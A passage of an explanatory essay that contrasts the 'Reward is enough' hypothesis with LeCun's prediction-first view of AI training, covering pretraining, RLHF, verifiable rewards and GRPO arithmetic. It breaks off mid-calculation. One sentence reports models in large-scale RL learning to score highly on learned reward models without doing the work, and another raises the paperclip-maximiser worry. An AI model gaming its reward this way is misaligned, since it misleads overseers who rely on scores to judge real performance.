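# "Reward is enough" versus pretraining first: where the general agency of AI systems comes from

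## How language models are trained by prediction and then by reward

Large language models are programs that read and write text, and since about 2024 developers have built the leading ones in two main stages. In the first, a neural network learns to predict text. In the second, it attempts tasks and receives a numerical score, the reward, for how the attempts turned out. The resulting systems can work on a programming job for an hour or more, running commands, reading the error messages and trying again. Researchers disagree about which stage produces that ability. "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by four reinforcement learning researchers, proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce general intelligence. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave the best-known statement of the rival view in 2016, when he compared intelligence to a cake in which prediction is the bulk and reward only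 the cherry. Neither side had proposed the two-stage method as a test of its view, and both can interpret its success as support.

### Learning to predict

The first stage is pretraining. Developers gather a very large body of mostly human-made text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the network estimates how likely each possible token is to come next, and training then adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, a network with parameters $\theta$ lowers the loss

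$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is large wherever the network gave the actual token $x_t$ a low probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers. Learning one part of the data from another in this way is self-supervised learning, and pretraining is one instance of it. A model that has gone through pretraining and no further training is a base model. To make it write, a program draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

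*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters that was trained to predict text. GPT-3 could take on a new task from an instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it got 64% right with no examples and 71% with several. The higher score equalled the best results of models that were fine-tuned for the task and also worked without reference texts. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. The team could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning such tasks on the spot or recognising them from its training, and they thought the answer probably differed from task to task.

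A base model is trained only to continue text. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer, another question or an advertisement, so a good predictor gives some probability to each. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that language models often fail to follow instructions because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. GPT-3 could often do what people wanted, but only with careful prompting. On tasks where its answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, it made things up 41% of the time.

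Brown and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They listed as a limitation that the training objective weights every token equally, regardless of importance. They also suggested that a useful assistant might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions than as making predictions. They expected scaling up pure prediction to hit limits, and they listed reinforcement learning among the remedies.

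### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions obtain more reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard formal picture, which consists of an agent and an environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action based on everything it has observed and done so far, and the environment responds with the next observation. The agent is only the part that makes decisions, so a robot's body belongs to the environment. One of the observations is the reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. The agent aims to maximise its cumulative reward, for instance the sum over all steps.

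An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. For a language model, each token it writes is an action, and the policy is its probabilities for the next token. On a maths problem, the environment does almost nothing until a checker looks at the final answer. On a programming task, the environment includes the computer where the model runs commands, and each command returns some output.

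A pretrained model therefore has a policy before it receives any reward. Its prior is the knowledge and tendencies it has at that point. In learning from scratch, by contrast, RL starts from random weights and uses no human data.

Both sides want to explain general agency, the ability to pursue goals over many steps and in many kinds of task while adjusting to what happens along the way. Silver and colleagues mean something close to this by general intelligence, which they describe as a flexible ability to achieve varied goals in different contexts. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions of an AI agent and identifies four properties that come in degrees: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Its account doesn't require beliefs or desires like a person's, so an observer can look for general agency in behaviour.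 The Go program AlphaGo pursues one goal through a long game and adapts to every move its opponent makes, but it can only play Go. GPT-3 can write about almost any subject, but by itself it does nothing after its reply. A system would be better evidence of general agency if it finished long tasks of kinds absent from its training and changed course when a command failed or a file was missing.

### From human preferences to checked results

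Developers have used two different sources of reward for language models. From 2022 the usual one was human preference. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts for the model to copy. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used RL to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

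A reward model measures what raters tend to like, which is an imperfect stand-in for whether a proof or program is correct. From 2024, developers turned to outcome reward, which scores only the final result of an attempt, such as a correct answer or a passed test. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the approach its common name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and described it as the older method with a verification function in place of the reward model. In *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models, Lambert contrasts an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no definitive score, with tasks that have checkable results. The sum of the primes below 20 can be checked against the correct answer, 77, and a function for Fibonacci numbers can be tested by whether it returns 55 for the tenth. He adds that the clean split is mostly for teaching, since developers now mix many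 kinds of reward.

Reasoning RL trains a model to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a minimal version. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, started from a base model, with no training on worked human solutions between pretraining and RL. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required markers, but not on what the reasoning contained. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen models in large-scale RL learn to get high scores from such reward models without doing the work.

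### One step of reasoning RL

R1-Zero was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. To tell good attempts from poor ones, RL needs a baseline, which is the level of reward to expect. The earlier standard algorithm got its baseline from an extra network about as large as the model. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several attempts at the same question.

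Suppose the question is a maths problem. The trainer samples eight attempts, each with its own reasoning and its own final answer. A checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two of the eight are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that mean, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ then gets a weight, known in RL as its advantage:

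$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

This gives each correct attempt a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one a weight of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The trainer then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two correct attempts more probable and those in the six wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these weights. To keep the change small, the trainer caps each update and usually penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

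Every token in an attempt carries the same weight, so if a correct answer includes a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. The useful steps stand out only over many attempts. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

With eight attempts, the weights depend only on how many succeed:

| Correct out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Weight of a correct attempt | Weight of a wrong attempt |
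|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A correct answer gets the most weight when it is the only one in its group, but the update as a whole is strongest when half the answers are correct. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when answers are rewarded only as right or wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards is exactly the factor that scales the update.

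If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of reward can therefore strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, which at the start of RL depends on its prior.

This case is common in practice. If a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts on average, a group of eight attempts will contain no success about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded solve rates for 215,608 maths problems that 44% of groups of eight give the model nothing to learn from, though this includes easy problems where all eight attempts succeed. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the hard end of the range the "dead zone" and points out that no amount of sampling helps when the probability of success is exactly zero. Lambert lists many teams that work around this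 by testing problems beforehand and keeping those the model solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time.

The zero comes from comparing attempts with their own group, and other scoring rules avoid it. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) studies a rule that gives +1 to every correct attempt and −1 to every wrong one, regardless of the rest of the group. A group of eight failures then pushes the model away from all eight, which on average raises the chance that a later group contains a success. This only reduces the problem. Moving away from wrong answers does not identify the right one, and the expected gain shrinks with the success rate, to practically nothing for a model that hardly ever succeeds.

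### Counting what a model can reach

Since so much hangs on whether a model ever succeeds, researchers report more than its average accuracy. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplies the usual way to estimate it. For each problem, sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random draw of $k$ from the $n$ would include a success:

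$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the example above, two of the eight attempts are correct, so pass@1 is 0.25. There are 70 ways to pick four attempts from the eight, and 15 of them contain only failures, so the estimate for pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The estimate rises quickly with k. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a program-writing model that passes its tests in 50 of 200 attempts. Its pass@1 is also 0.25, but its pass@10 is above 0.9.

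Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems in one attempt, while pass@k at a large k measures how many problems it can solve at all. Reward training could raise pass@1 without raising pass@k at a large k. The debate over whether such training creates abilities or selects existing ones is largely about whether this happens.

### The dispute in dates

- **2016.** LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, presents the cake at NIPS, a machine learning conference. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) records the wording: unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning the icing, RL the cherry. In the slides of LeCun (2017) the bulk is "Unsupervised/Predictive Learning", a category that takes in what developers now call pretraining.
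- **2020.** OpenAI describes GPT-3, and large language models become the main example of what prediction can do.
- **May 2021.** "Reward is enough" appears online in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, with its hypothesis that the abilities associated with intelligence arise in the service of maximising reward.
- **September 2024.** OpenAI releases a preview of o1, a model that large-scale RL has taught to reason before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily with more RL, and also with more time to think.
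- **January 2025.** DeepSeek publishes R1 and its training recipe, including R1-Zero, whose score on the same exam went from 15.6% to 77.9% during RL.
- **2026.** Reward training moves on to long tasks with tools. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, shows data from one day of a training run at Microsoft AI, in which the median attempt at a software engineering task lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns.

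## The case that maximising reward is enough

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton published "Reward is enough" while working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The paper makes two claims, one about what intelligence is for and one about how to build it. A reader could accept the first and still think the proposed method would fail.

"Reward is enough" proposes that the purpose of intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", and calls this the reward-is-enough hypothesis. On this view, perception, memory, language and other abilities exist because they help an agent get more of whatever its reward measures. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the agent works internally. An evolved brain, a hand-written program and a network that learned from text would all fit it, if they were good at getting reward.

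"Reward is enough" argues that the most general way to get an agent that maximises reward is to let it learn by trial and error. It conjectures that powerful learners of this kind will become generally intelligent in practice if the environment is complex enough. Sutton distinguished this proposed solution from the problem the paper describes when the psychologist Stephen Hanson interviewed him for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson asked why the paper had so little about how agents build internal models of the world, and Sutton replied that it was a paper about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

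### Squirrels, pebbles and Go

Most of the argument for the hypothesis consists of examples. Suppose a squirrel's reward is satiation. To stay fed, it needs perception to tell good nuts from bad ones, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to bury them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to bluff about where they are so that they aren't stolen. The squirrel gets no separate reward for remembering, but it has to remember to avoid going hungry. The reward can be very simple because the difficulty comes from the environment, where nuts vary in shape, snow covers the ground and the squirrel gets old.

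AI researchers had usually given each ability its own goal, such as labelling images for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues think a single shared goal, maximising reward, explains more. It explains why an agent needs each ability (telling crocodiles from logs, for example, helps it avoid being eaten), and abilities that develop to serve one goal already work together.

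The extreme case in "Reward is enough" is an agent that gets +1 each time it picks up a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise and handle pebbles, find beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, talk people into helping, quarry and shape new pebbles, and eventually invent machinery or run a pebble-collecting corporation. The paper argues that if even this reward calls for so much, many different rewards should lead to similar general abilities, as long as the world is as complicated as ours.

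The argument depends heavily on the word "maximise". An agent might need to set up a corporation to collect as many pebbles as possible, but it could collect a fair number with just a beach and a bucket. Squirrels have been trying to satisfy their hunger in the natural world for a very long time without developing human-level intelligence. Silver and colleagues can answer that every agent has a limited capacity, such as a limited number of neurons, and that a squirrel does what its brain allows. That is reasonable, but it means the pebble example describes an ideal maximiser, and only the conjecture implies that an actual learner would come close to that ideal.

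"Reward is enough" supports its conjecture mainly with the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining the results. AlphaZero improved at all of them by maximising a single reward. It found new openings and learned to balance influence against territory, a trade-off nobody had satisfactorily formalised. The same method then learned different skills in chess and shogi.

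Silver and colleagues admit that such examples are far narrower than the environments animals face. Slides on the paper for a 2025 McGill University course say more bluntly that most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough". The slides present the paper as a thought experiment and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title.

Silver and colleagues also don't guarantee sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs before it learns something. They say that the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the agent's built-in biases, and that learning could fail in some constructed environments. They also allow that a good agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered yet. These are fair admissions, but they make the conjecture hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failed attempt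 on the wrong algorithm or too poor an environment. The words "in practice" do limit this defence, because an agent that learned far too slowly to be practical would not satisfy the conjecture.

### Language as a means to an end

Language was a difficult case for "Reward is enough", because by 2021 the most impressive results had come from predicting text. Silver and colleagues acknowledged this success but doubted that it would extend to everything people do with language. They argued that people talk while they look and move, as when two of them carry an awkward object through a door. People also talk to get results, so a salesperson learns whatever phrasing sells. What they need to say depends on who and where they are. A miner needs to discuss whether the rock will hold, and a farmer whether the soil is fertile. New needs also arise, and no collection of old text will contain the most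 effective way to talk about controlling a disease that has just appeared.

"Reward is enough" argues that an agent learns language because language helps it get more reward. An agent that understands a shout of "danger" can avoid harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog can get the stick. If its meals depend on negotiating with others, it needs to learn to negotiate.

These are good reasons for having a language, but they don't explain how an agent would learn one. An agent that starts with nothing gets no reward for speaking until it can say something useful, and it would have to learn English from people who already speak it. Much human knowledge would then reach the agent through its environment, which affects whether pretraining fits the theory.

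### The objections to prediction, imitation and recorded data

Silver and colleagues also consider what else might be enough for intelligence. They say that prediction and other kinds of unsupervised learning may help an agent understand its experience, but do not provide a principle for choosing actions. A farmer with a perfect weather forecast, for example, still needs a goal to decide what to plant. They therefore conclude that prediction "cannot in isolation be enough for goal-oriented intelligence".

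Most text, however, is a record of what people chose to write, so a base model does have a way of choosing actions, which is to imitate what a person would probably have done. "Reward is enough" has a separate objection to imitation. It grants that one might imagine every human ability emerging from enough human data, but argues that such a system would be poorly equipped for non-human goals in non-human environments and might never go beyond the behaviour that people already show.

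"Reward is enough" also argues that offline learning, which means learning from a fixed collection of data with no chance to act, can solve only problems that the data already largely solve. For example, a huge set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show anybody how to build a nut harvester. A learner can generalise beyond its data, but the paper predicts that this will always be imperfect in a complex environment. An agent that interacts can find out which of its beliefs are wrong, fix the ones that matter most for its current task and try things that nobody in the data tried.

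### Does pretraining count?

It isn't obvious whether a language model that goes through both stages of training is an example of the 2021 thesis or a counterexample, and the paper has passages that support each reading.

Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may need innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle, for example, has to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. Animals get such knowledge from evolution, and artificial agents can have it "by design". Pretraining might count as design. Silver and colleagues also list libraries, teachers, toys and tools among the things in an environment that shape an agent, and they expect a good agent to use whatever it finds there. Silver and Sutton later added, in a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), that the environments they mean may include human interaction and rewards from human feedback.

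"Reward is enough" (2021) stresses that innate knowledge must be limited, partly because useful prior knowledge is hard to construct. The richer the environment and the longer the agent's life, the more it should depend on what it learns for itself. Learning from a library in the environment also differs from pretraining. A child picks up a book because something makes reading worthwhile, and can then check what it says. In pretraining, developers choose the text, and the model learns from it before it has any reward to pursue.

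Silver and colleagues note that a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour, but say they intend their hypothesis to be "much stronger": the abilities should arise as by-products of pursuing some other, practical goal. This rules out making pretraining fit the hypothesis by calling its prediction score a reward.

"Reward is enough" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, an agent that starts without human data should reach general intelligence by trial and error, and pretraining is at most a shortcut. On the loose reading, any amount of the agent's ability may come from human data, as long as the agent ends up maximising reward. The loose reading is a good fit for language models from 2024 onwards. It also barely conflicts with Yann LeCun's view, which gives reinforcement learning a small role.

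Four predictions come out of the paper:

| Prediction | Reading | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward suffices without human data | Strict only | Agents that learn from scratch stay narrow, even with rich environments and huge amounts of experience |
| Prediction alone does not yield goal-directed intelligence | Both | A base model carries out long tasks with no reward training |
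| Offline data set a ceiling, and interaction breaks it | Both | Reward training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do |
| General abilities emerge under many different rewards | Both, though only the strict reading expects it from a random start | Training on one kind of reward helps only with tasks of that kind |

"Reward is enough" does not specify how much experience an agent needs, so failures to learn from scratch are weaker evidence against it than they seem. The prediction about ceilings is easier to test because researchers can compare the same model before and after reward training.

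### The charge of circularity

Within weeks of its publication, Herbert Roitblat attacked "Reward is enough" as "so vague as to be almost meaningless" in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He argues that Silver and colleagues' explanation of intelligence by reward maximisation is circular, because they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success at goals by reward. He compares them to the candidate doctor in Molière who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

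Sutton came close to granting that the hypothesis is true by definition when he told Hanson that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But the hypothesis makes a substantive claim about particular abilities, because it isn't true by definition that one simple reward would lead to language, memory and social skill together. An agent trained to collect pebbles might become very good at sorting them and be able to do nothing else.

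A better objection, from Roitblat, is that reward only selects among things an agent already does. A mouse put in a cave won't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, because it never does anything that a reward for flying could strengthen. He thinks AlphaZero's designers had done much of the work before it played a game. They gave it the rules, a way to search through possible moves and a setup in which legal moves were the only possible actions, so it never had to learn that piling up Go stones doesn't help it win. He sees no evidence that it could learn Monopoly.

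A reader replied in the comments that nobody in this debate believes the brain starts out blank. The reader wrote that survival and reproduction are themselves a kind of reward, and that they shaped the mechanisms animals inherit. That explanation works for animals, but somebody still has to supply an AI system's starting point or run something like evolution to produce it.

Roitblat's objection still applies to language models, though in a different form. They can in principle produce any sentence, including ones nobody has written, but on a hard problem they have little chance of producing the right one, as when all eight attempts in a group fail. The selection argument is therefore a stronger objection to the strict reading than the charge of circularity, because it raises the question of what makes the first success likely.

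### Whether one number can stand for every goal

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept the use of reward but object to making it a single number. Animals balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and a useful machine would also have to balance several aims. Silver and colleagues had said that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues point out that some good compromises cannot be reached with any weighting.

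Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety, and its owner wants the balanced one. If the reward gives speed a weight of $w$ and safety a weight of $1-w$, the policies' rewards are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no value of $w$ gives the balanced policy the highest reward.

The obvious reply is to use a different formula that still gives a single number. If the robot's reward is the lower of its two scores, the balanced policy gets 4 and the others get 0. But no single number can in general represent the strict priorities that Vamplew and colleagues mention, where safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. They also make a practical point that seems harder to dismiss, which is that an agent that has only received a total can't adjust quickly when its user's priorities change,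 whereas one that keeps separate scores can.

Despite their title, Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and for language simpler than people use. They also accept that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal ones. Evolution did roughly this, since selection for reproduction produced animals with separate drives. But they think it is more practical to design the separate rewards. The remaining dispute is mostly about engineering and safety. They think the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that consumes all available resources to make paperclips, and they worry that Silver and colleagues call for general AI without discussing the danger.

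Precup and Singh, two of the four who wrote "Reward is enough", also helped to prove a limit on what rewards can express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. One example is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, the reward cannot depend on which way the agent moved last time.

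Another of their examples has a short proof. Imagine an agent that alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room presses a red or a blue button. The task is to press red in exactly one room. Write $r_1$ and $b_1$ for the total reward from always pressing red or blue in room 1, and $r_2$ and $b_2$ for room 2. The two acceptable policies earn $r_1 + b_2$ and $b_1 + r_2$. The two unacceptable ones earn $r_1 + r_2$ and $b_1 + b_2$. But

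$$(r_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + r_2) = (r_1 + r_2) + (b_1 + b_2),$$

so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones, whatever the rewards are.

Such tasks turned up when Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random for small environments. Under nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. They also describe an efficient method that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for when a Markovian reward can express three classes of task, including those with several objectives and those where risk matters.

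None of this weakens the 2021 thesis much. In Silver and colleagues' formal setup, what the environment returns, including the reward, can depend on the whole history. A language model's state is all the text so far, so it already includes the history. Silver and colleagues also distinguish their claim from the older "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal can be expressed as a reward. *On Tasks and Rewards*, a set of slides from Precup's teaching, makes the same distinction. The proof counts against the older hypothesis, but the pebble argument requires only one reward that works, and a reward for pebbles is easy to write down.

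### Trivial or wrong?

Steven Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, asks in *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) whether the reward is supposed to act across generations, as in evolution, or within one lifetime. If evolution counts as reward maximisation, then of course reward is enough for perception and language, because evolution produced humans, who have both. If the claim is about learning within a lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false of brains, which also learn by prediction and have several separate training signals and some circuits that don't learn.

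He argues that a brain should be built like that because the parts that find out what is true should not learn from whether the truth is pleasant. In his example, Ned's whole brain learns from one signal, so after a bad experience every part of it changes to make that experience less likely. Ned goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, which is reasonable. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider.

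Byrnes guesses that Silver and colleagues would answer that a system with predictive parts is still reinforcement learning, but more sophisticated. They wrote roughly that, saying that an agent may use "additional experiential signals" to get more reward later, and that some agents learn to predict their observations so that they can plan. They also accept both sides of the dilemma Byrnes poses about evolution. Evolutionary fitness may explain a baby's brain, and trial-and-error learning may explain how it develops into an adult's.

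This defence makes "reward is enough" less informative. If predictive learning counts as part of a reward-maximising agent whenever it helps, the claim no longer specifies how much of the learning comes from reward, which was the point of LeCun's cake analogy. Byrnes himself expects that advanced AI will choose its actions by reinforcement learning, with self-supervised learning as a further component. This is close to how developers now build language models.

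### What changed by 2025

When Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in April 2025, language models dominated the field. They credit these models with "a sweeping level of generality" and concede that reinforcement learning, their own tradition, had not matched it. Its agents had mastered Go, poker and StarCraft, but they did not progress from simulations with precise rewards to the open-ended real world. This record is uncomfortable for anyone who holds the strict reading, because researchers had turned to human data for the breadth that trial and error alone had not provided.

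They argue that the ability to discover new knowledge was lost along the way. They expected developers to run out of high-quality human data soon, and new theorems or technologies aren't in that data anyway. An AI that had learned to reason from people a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of gods, and one that had learned from people three hundred years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by running experiments, and agents in the "era of experience" would do the same. They would learn continually over months or years, act through computers and instruments as well as conversation, and perhaps find ways of reasoning that don't resemble human thought.

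Silver and Sutton propose that agents get their rewards from the consequences of their actions. An expert who rates a cake recipe after only reading it is judging it before anyone has tasted the cake, and an agent that learns from such ratings can't discover anything the expert fails to appreciate. If somebody eats the cake and reports how it tasted, Silver and Sutton call that a grounded reward, even though the report comes from a human. A health assistant might get its reward from a user's heart rate, sleep and steps.

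The account of reward has changed a lot since the pebble example. Silver and Sutton still think a single signal might be enough for broad intelligence, but they doubt that it would give people an AI they could steer. They suggest a neural network that computes the reward from many signals according to what the user wants, such as getting fitter, and adjusts when the user is unhappy. The network still outputs one number, so Vamplew and colleagues would not be satisfied, but it does allow for the changing priorities they were worried about.

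Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. This supports the prediction that interaction gets past the limits of recorded data, but it doesn't support the idea that reward can do without such data. AlphaProof also combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's algorithm, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* explains.

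### Sutton's case against language models

Sutton went further in a podcast interview that September, *Richard Sutton*. Patel put it to him that pretraining gives a model a good prior, which lets it get some answers right and so begin to learn from experience. Sutton disagreed, saying that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and that a language model has none. When Patel suggested next-token prediction as a goal, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world."

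Sutton argues that a language model can't serve as a prior for reinforcement learning. A prior is an initial belief about the truth, so there has to be a truth for it to be about. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that gets reward, but a language model in conversation gets no such signal of whether what it said was right. He also thinks a language model has no model of the world. It can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen, and it doesn't change when something unexpected happens.

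Patel objected that models correct themselves mid-problem, and that a model which wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad seems to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton partly conceded the point, saying that mathematics is more like computation or planning and that in mathematics a system "can have a goal to find the proof". He did not think this applied to the physical world, where an agent has to learn how things work by trying them.

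The concession matters more than he allowed. He says in the same interview that where there is a definition of the right thing to do, people can supply prior knowledge and the agent can check it. Reward training with a checker provides such a definition, at least for mathematics and programming. His argument about goals therefore holds against a base model alone, but is much weaker against one that is then trained on outcome rewards. It is also hard to reconcile with his earlier essay with Silver, which suggests that the move to experience may already have begun with language models and cites DeepSeek's work as a success.

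Two parts of Sutton's case still stand. The first is that a trained model doesn't keep learning from ordinary use the way a squirrel learns from experience. Patel, who disagrees with much of the rest, considers this Sutton's best point. The second is the historical argument in Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", that methods which build in human knowledge eventually lose to methods that simply use more computation. He sees language models as a mixture, since they use enormous computation but also depend on human text, and he expects systems that learn from experience alone to overtake them. Patel asked why one couldn't start from a language model and add the experience afterwards. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle prevents this, but said it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this is because people get locked into the approach they started with.

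## The case that prediction does most of the work

Richard Sutton distrusts language models because they learn by predicting text rather than from the results of their own actions. Yann LeCun also distrusts them, but he objects to their reliance on text. He thinks people and animals learn most of what they know by prediction, and he wants machines that predict far more than words.

### The cake and its figures

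LeCun's cake analogy compares how much information different kinds of learning give a machine. His January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, include a number for each layer, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Part of the cake | Kind of learning | What the machine has to predict | Feedback per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
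| Sponge | Unsupervised or predictive | Any part of its input from the rest, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits |
| Icing | Supervised | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Cherry | "Pure" reinforcement learning | A single reward, given once in a while | "A few bits for some samples" |

LeCun thought the amounts mattered because a large network needs a lot of information to set its parameters. He quoted a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks: a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so a person has roughly 100,000 synapses to set for every second lived. Hinton argued that only the senses deliver that much information. The calculation makes the large assumption that experience has to set most of the synapses, but an occasional reward would provide far too little information.

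The slides also include the note "Not a jab at RL". LeCun's laboratory at Facebook worked on reinforcement learning and had just won a competition for programs that play the shooting game Doom. His doubts were about model-free RL, in which an agent learns which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what will happen next. He wrote that it works in games but not really in the real world. The abstract of his 2016 talk, *Predictive Learning*, describes predictive models of the world as a necessary component of planning and reinforcement learning. He also recommended Dyna, Sutton's 1991 design in which an agent tries actions in an internal model of the world before taking them.

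LeCun's agent also has goals. It simulates the results of possible actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. His design therefore avoids the objection in "Reward is enough" that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions. Unlike Silver and colleagues, he expects most of the agent's competence to come from observation.

In February 2019, LeCun renamed the sponge in his cake analogy from "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" learning, Synced reported. His slides from that October, *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019), kept the same figures. By then he was writing that filling in missing words "works great", while filling in missing parts of images worked only so-so.

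The 2019 slides also list how much practice reinforcement learning had needed. Programs needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to play Atari games as well as people do after 15 minutes. AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft, used 200 years of play, and a robot hand that handled a Rubik's cube used 10,000 years of simulation. Developers can run a game faster than real time on thousands of machines, but they can't speed up or copy the real world, where a mistake may also be fatal.

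Researchers at DeepMind replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, in which the cherries stood for the many rewards an agent can receive. Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture in a 2017 talk and gave the example of Hindsight Experience Replay, a method that treats whatever an agent achieved as if it had been the goal. If a robot arm pushes a puck to the wrong spot, the method uses that attempt as an example of how to reach that spot. This is a good reply, but the extra information comes from observing where the puck went, so the agent is learning from more than its reward.

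### The same count for a language model

LeCun had video in mind, but the sum is easy to redo for text. Suppose a model trains on ten trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. Suppose the model then makes ten million attempts at problems, and a checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The totals are at most

$$10^{13} \times 16.6 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ bits from prediction}, \qquad 10^{7} \times 1 = 10^{7} \text{ bits from reward},$$

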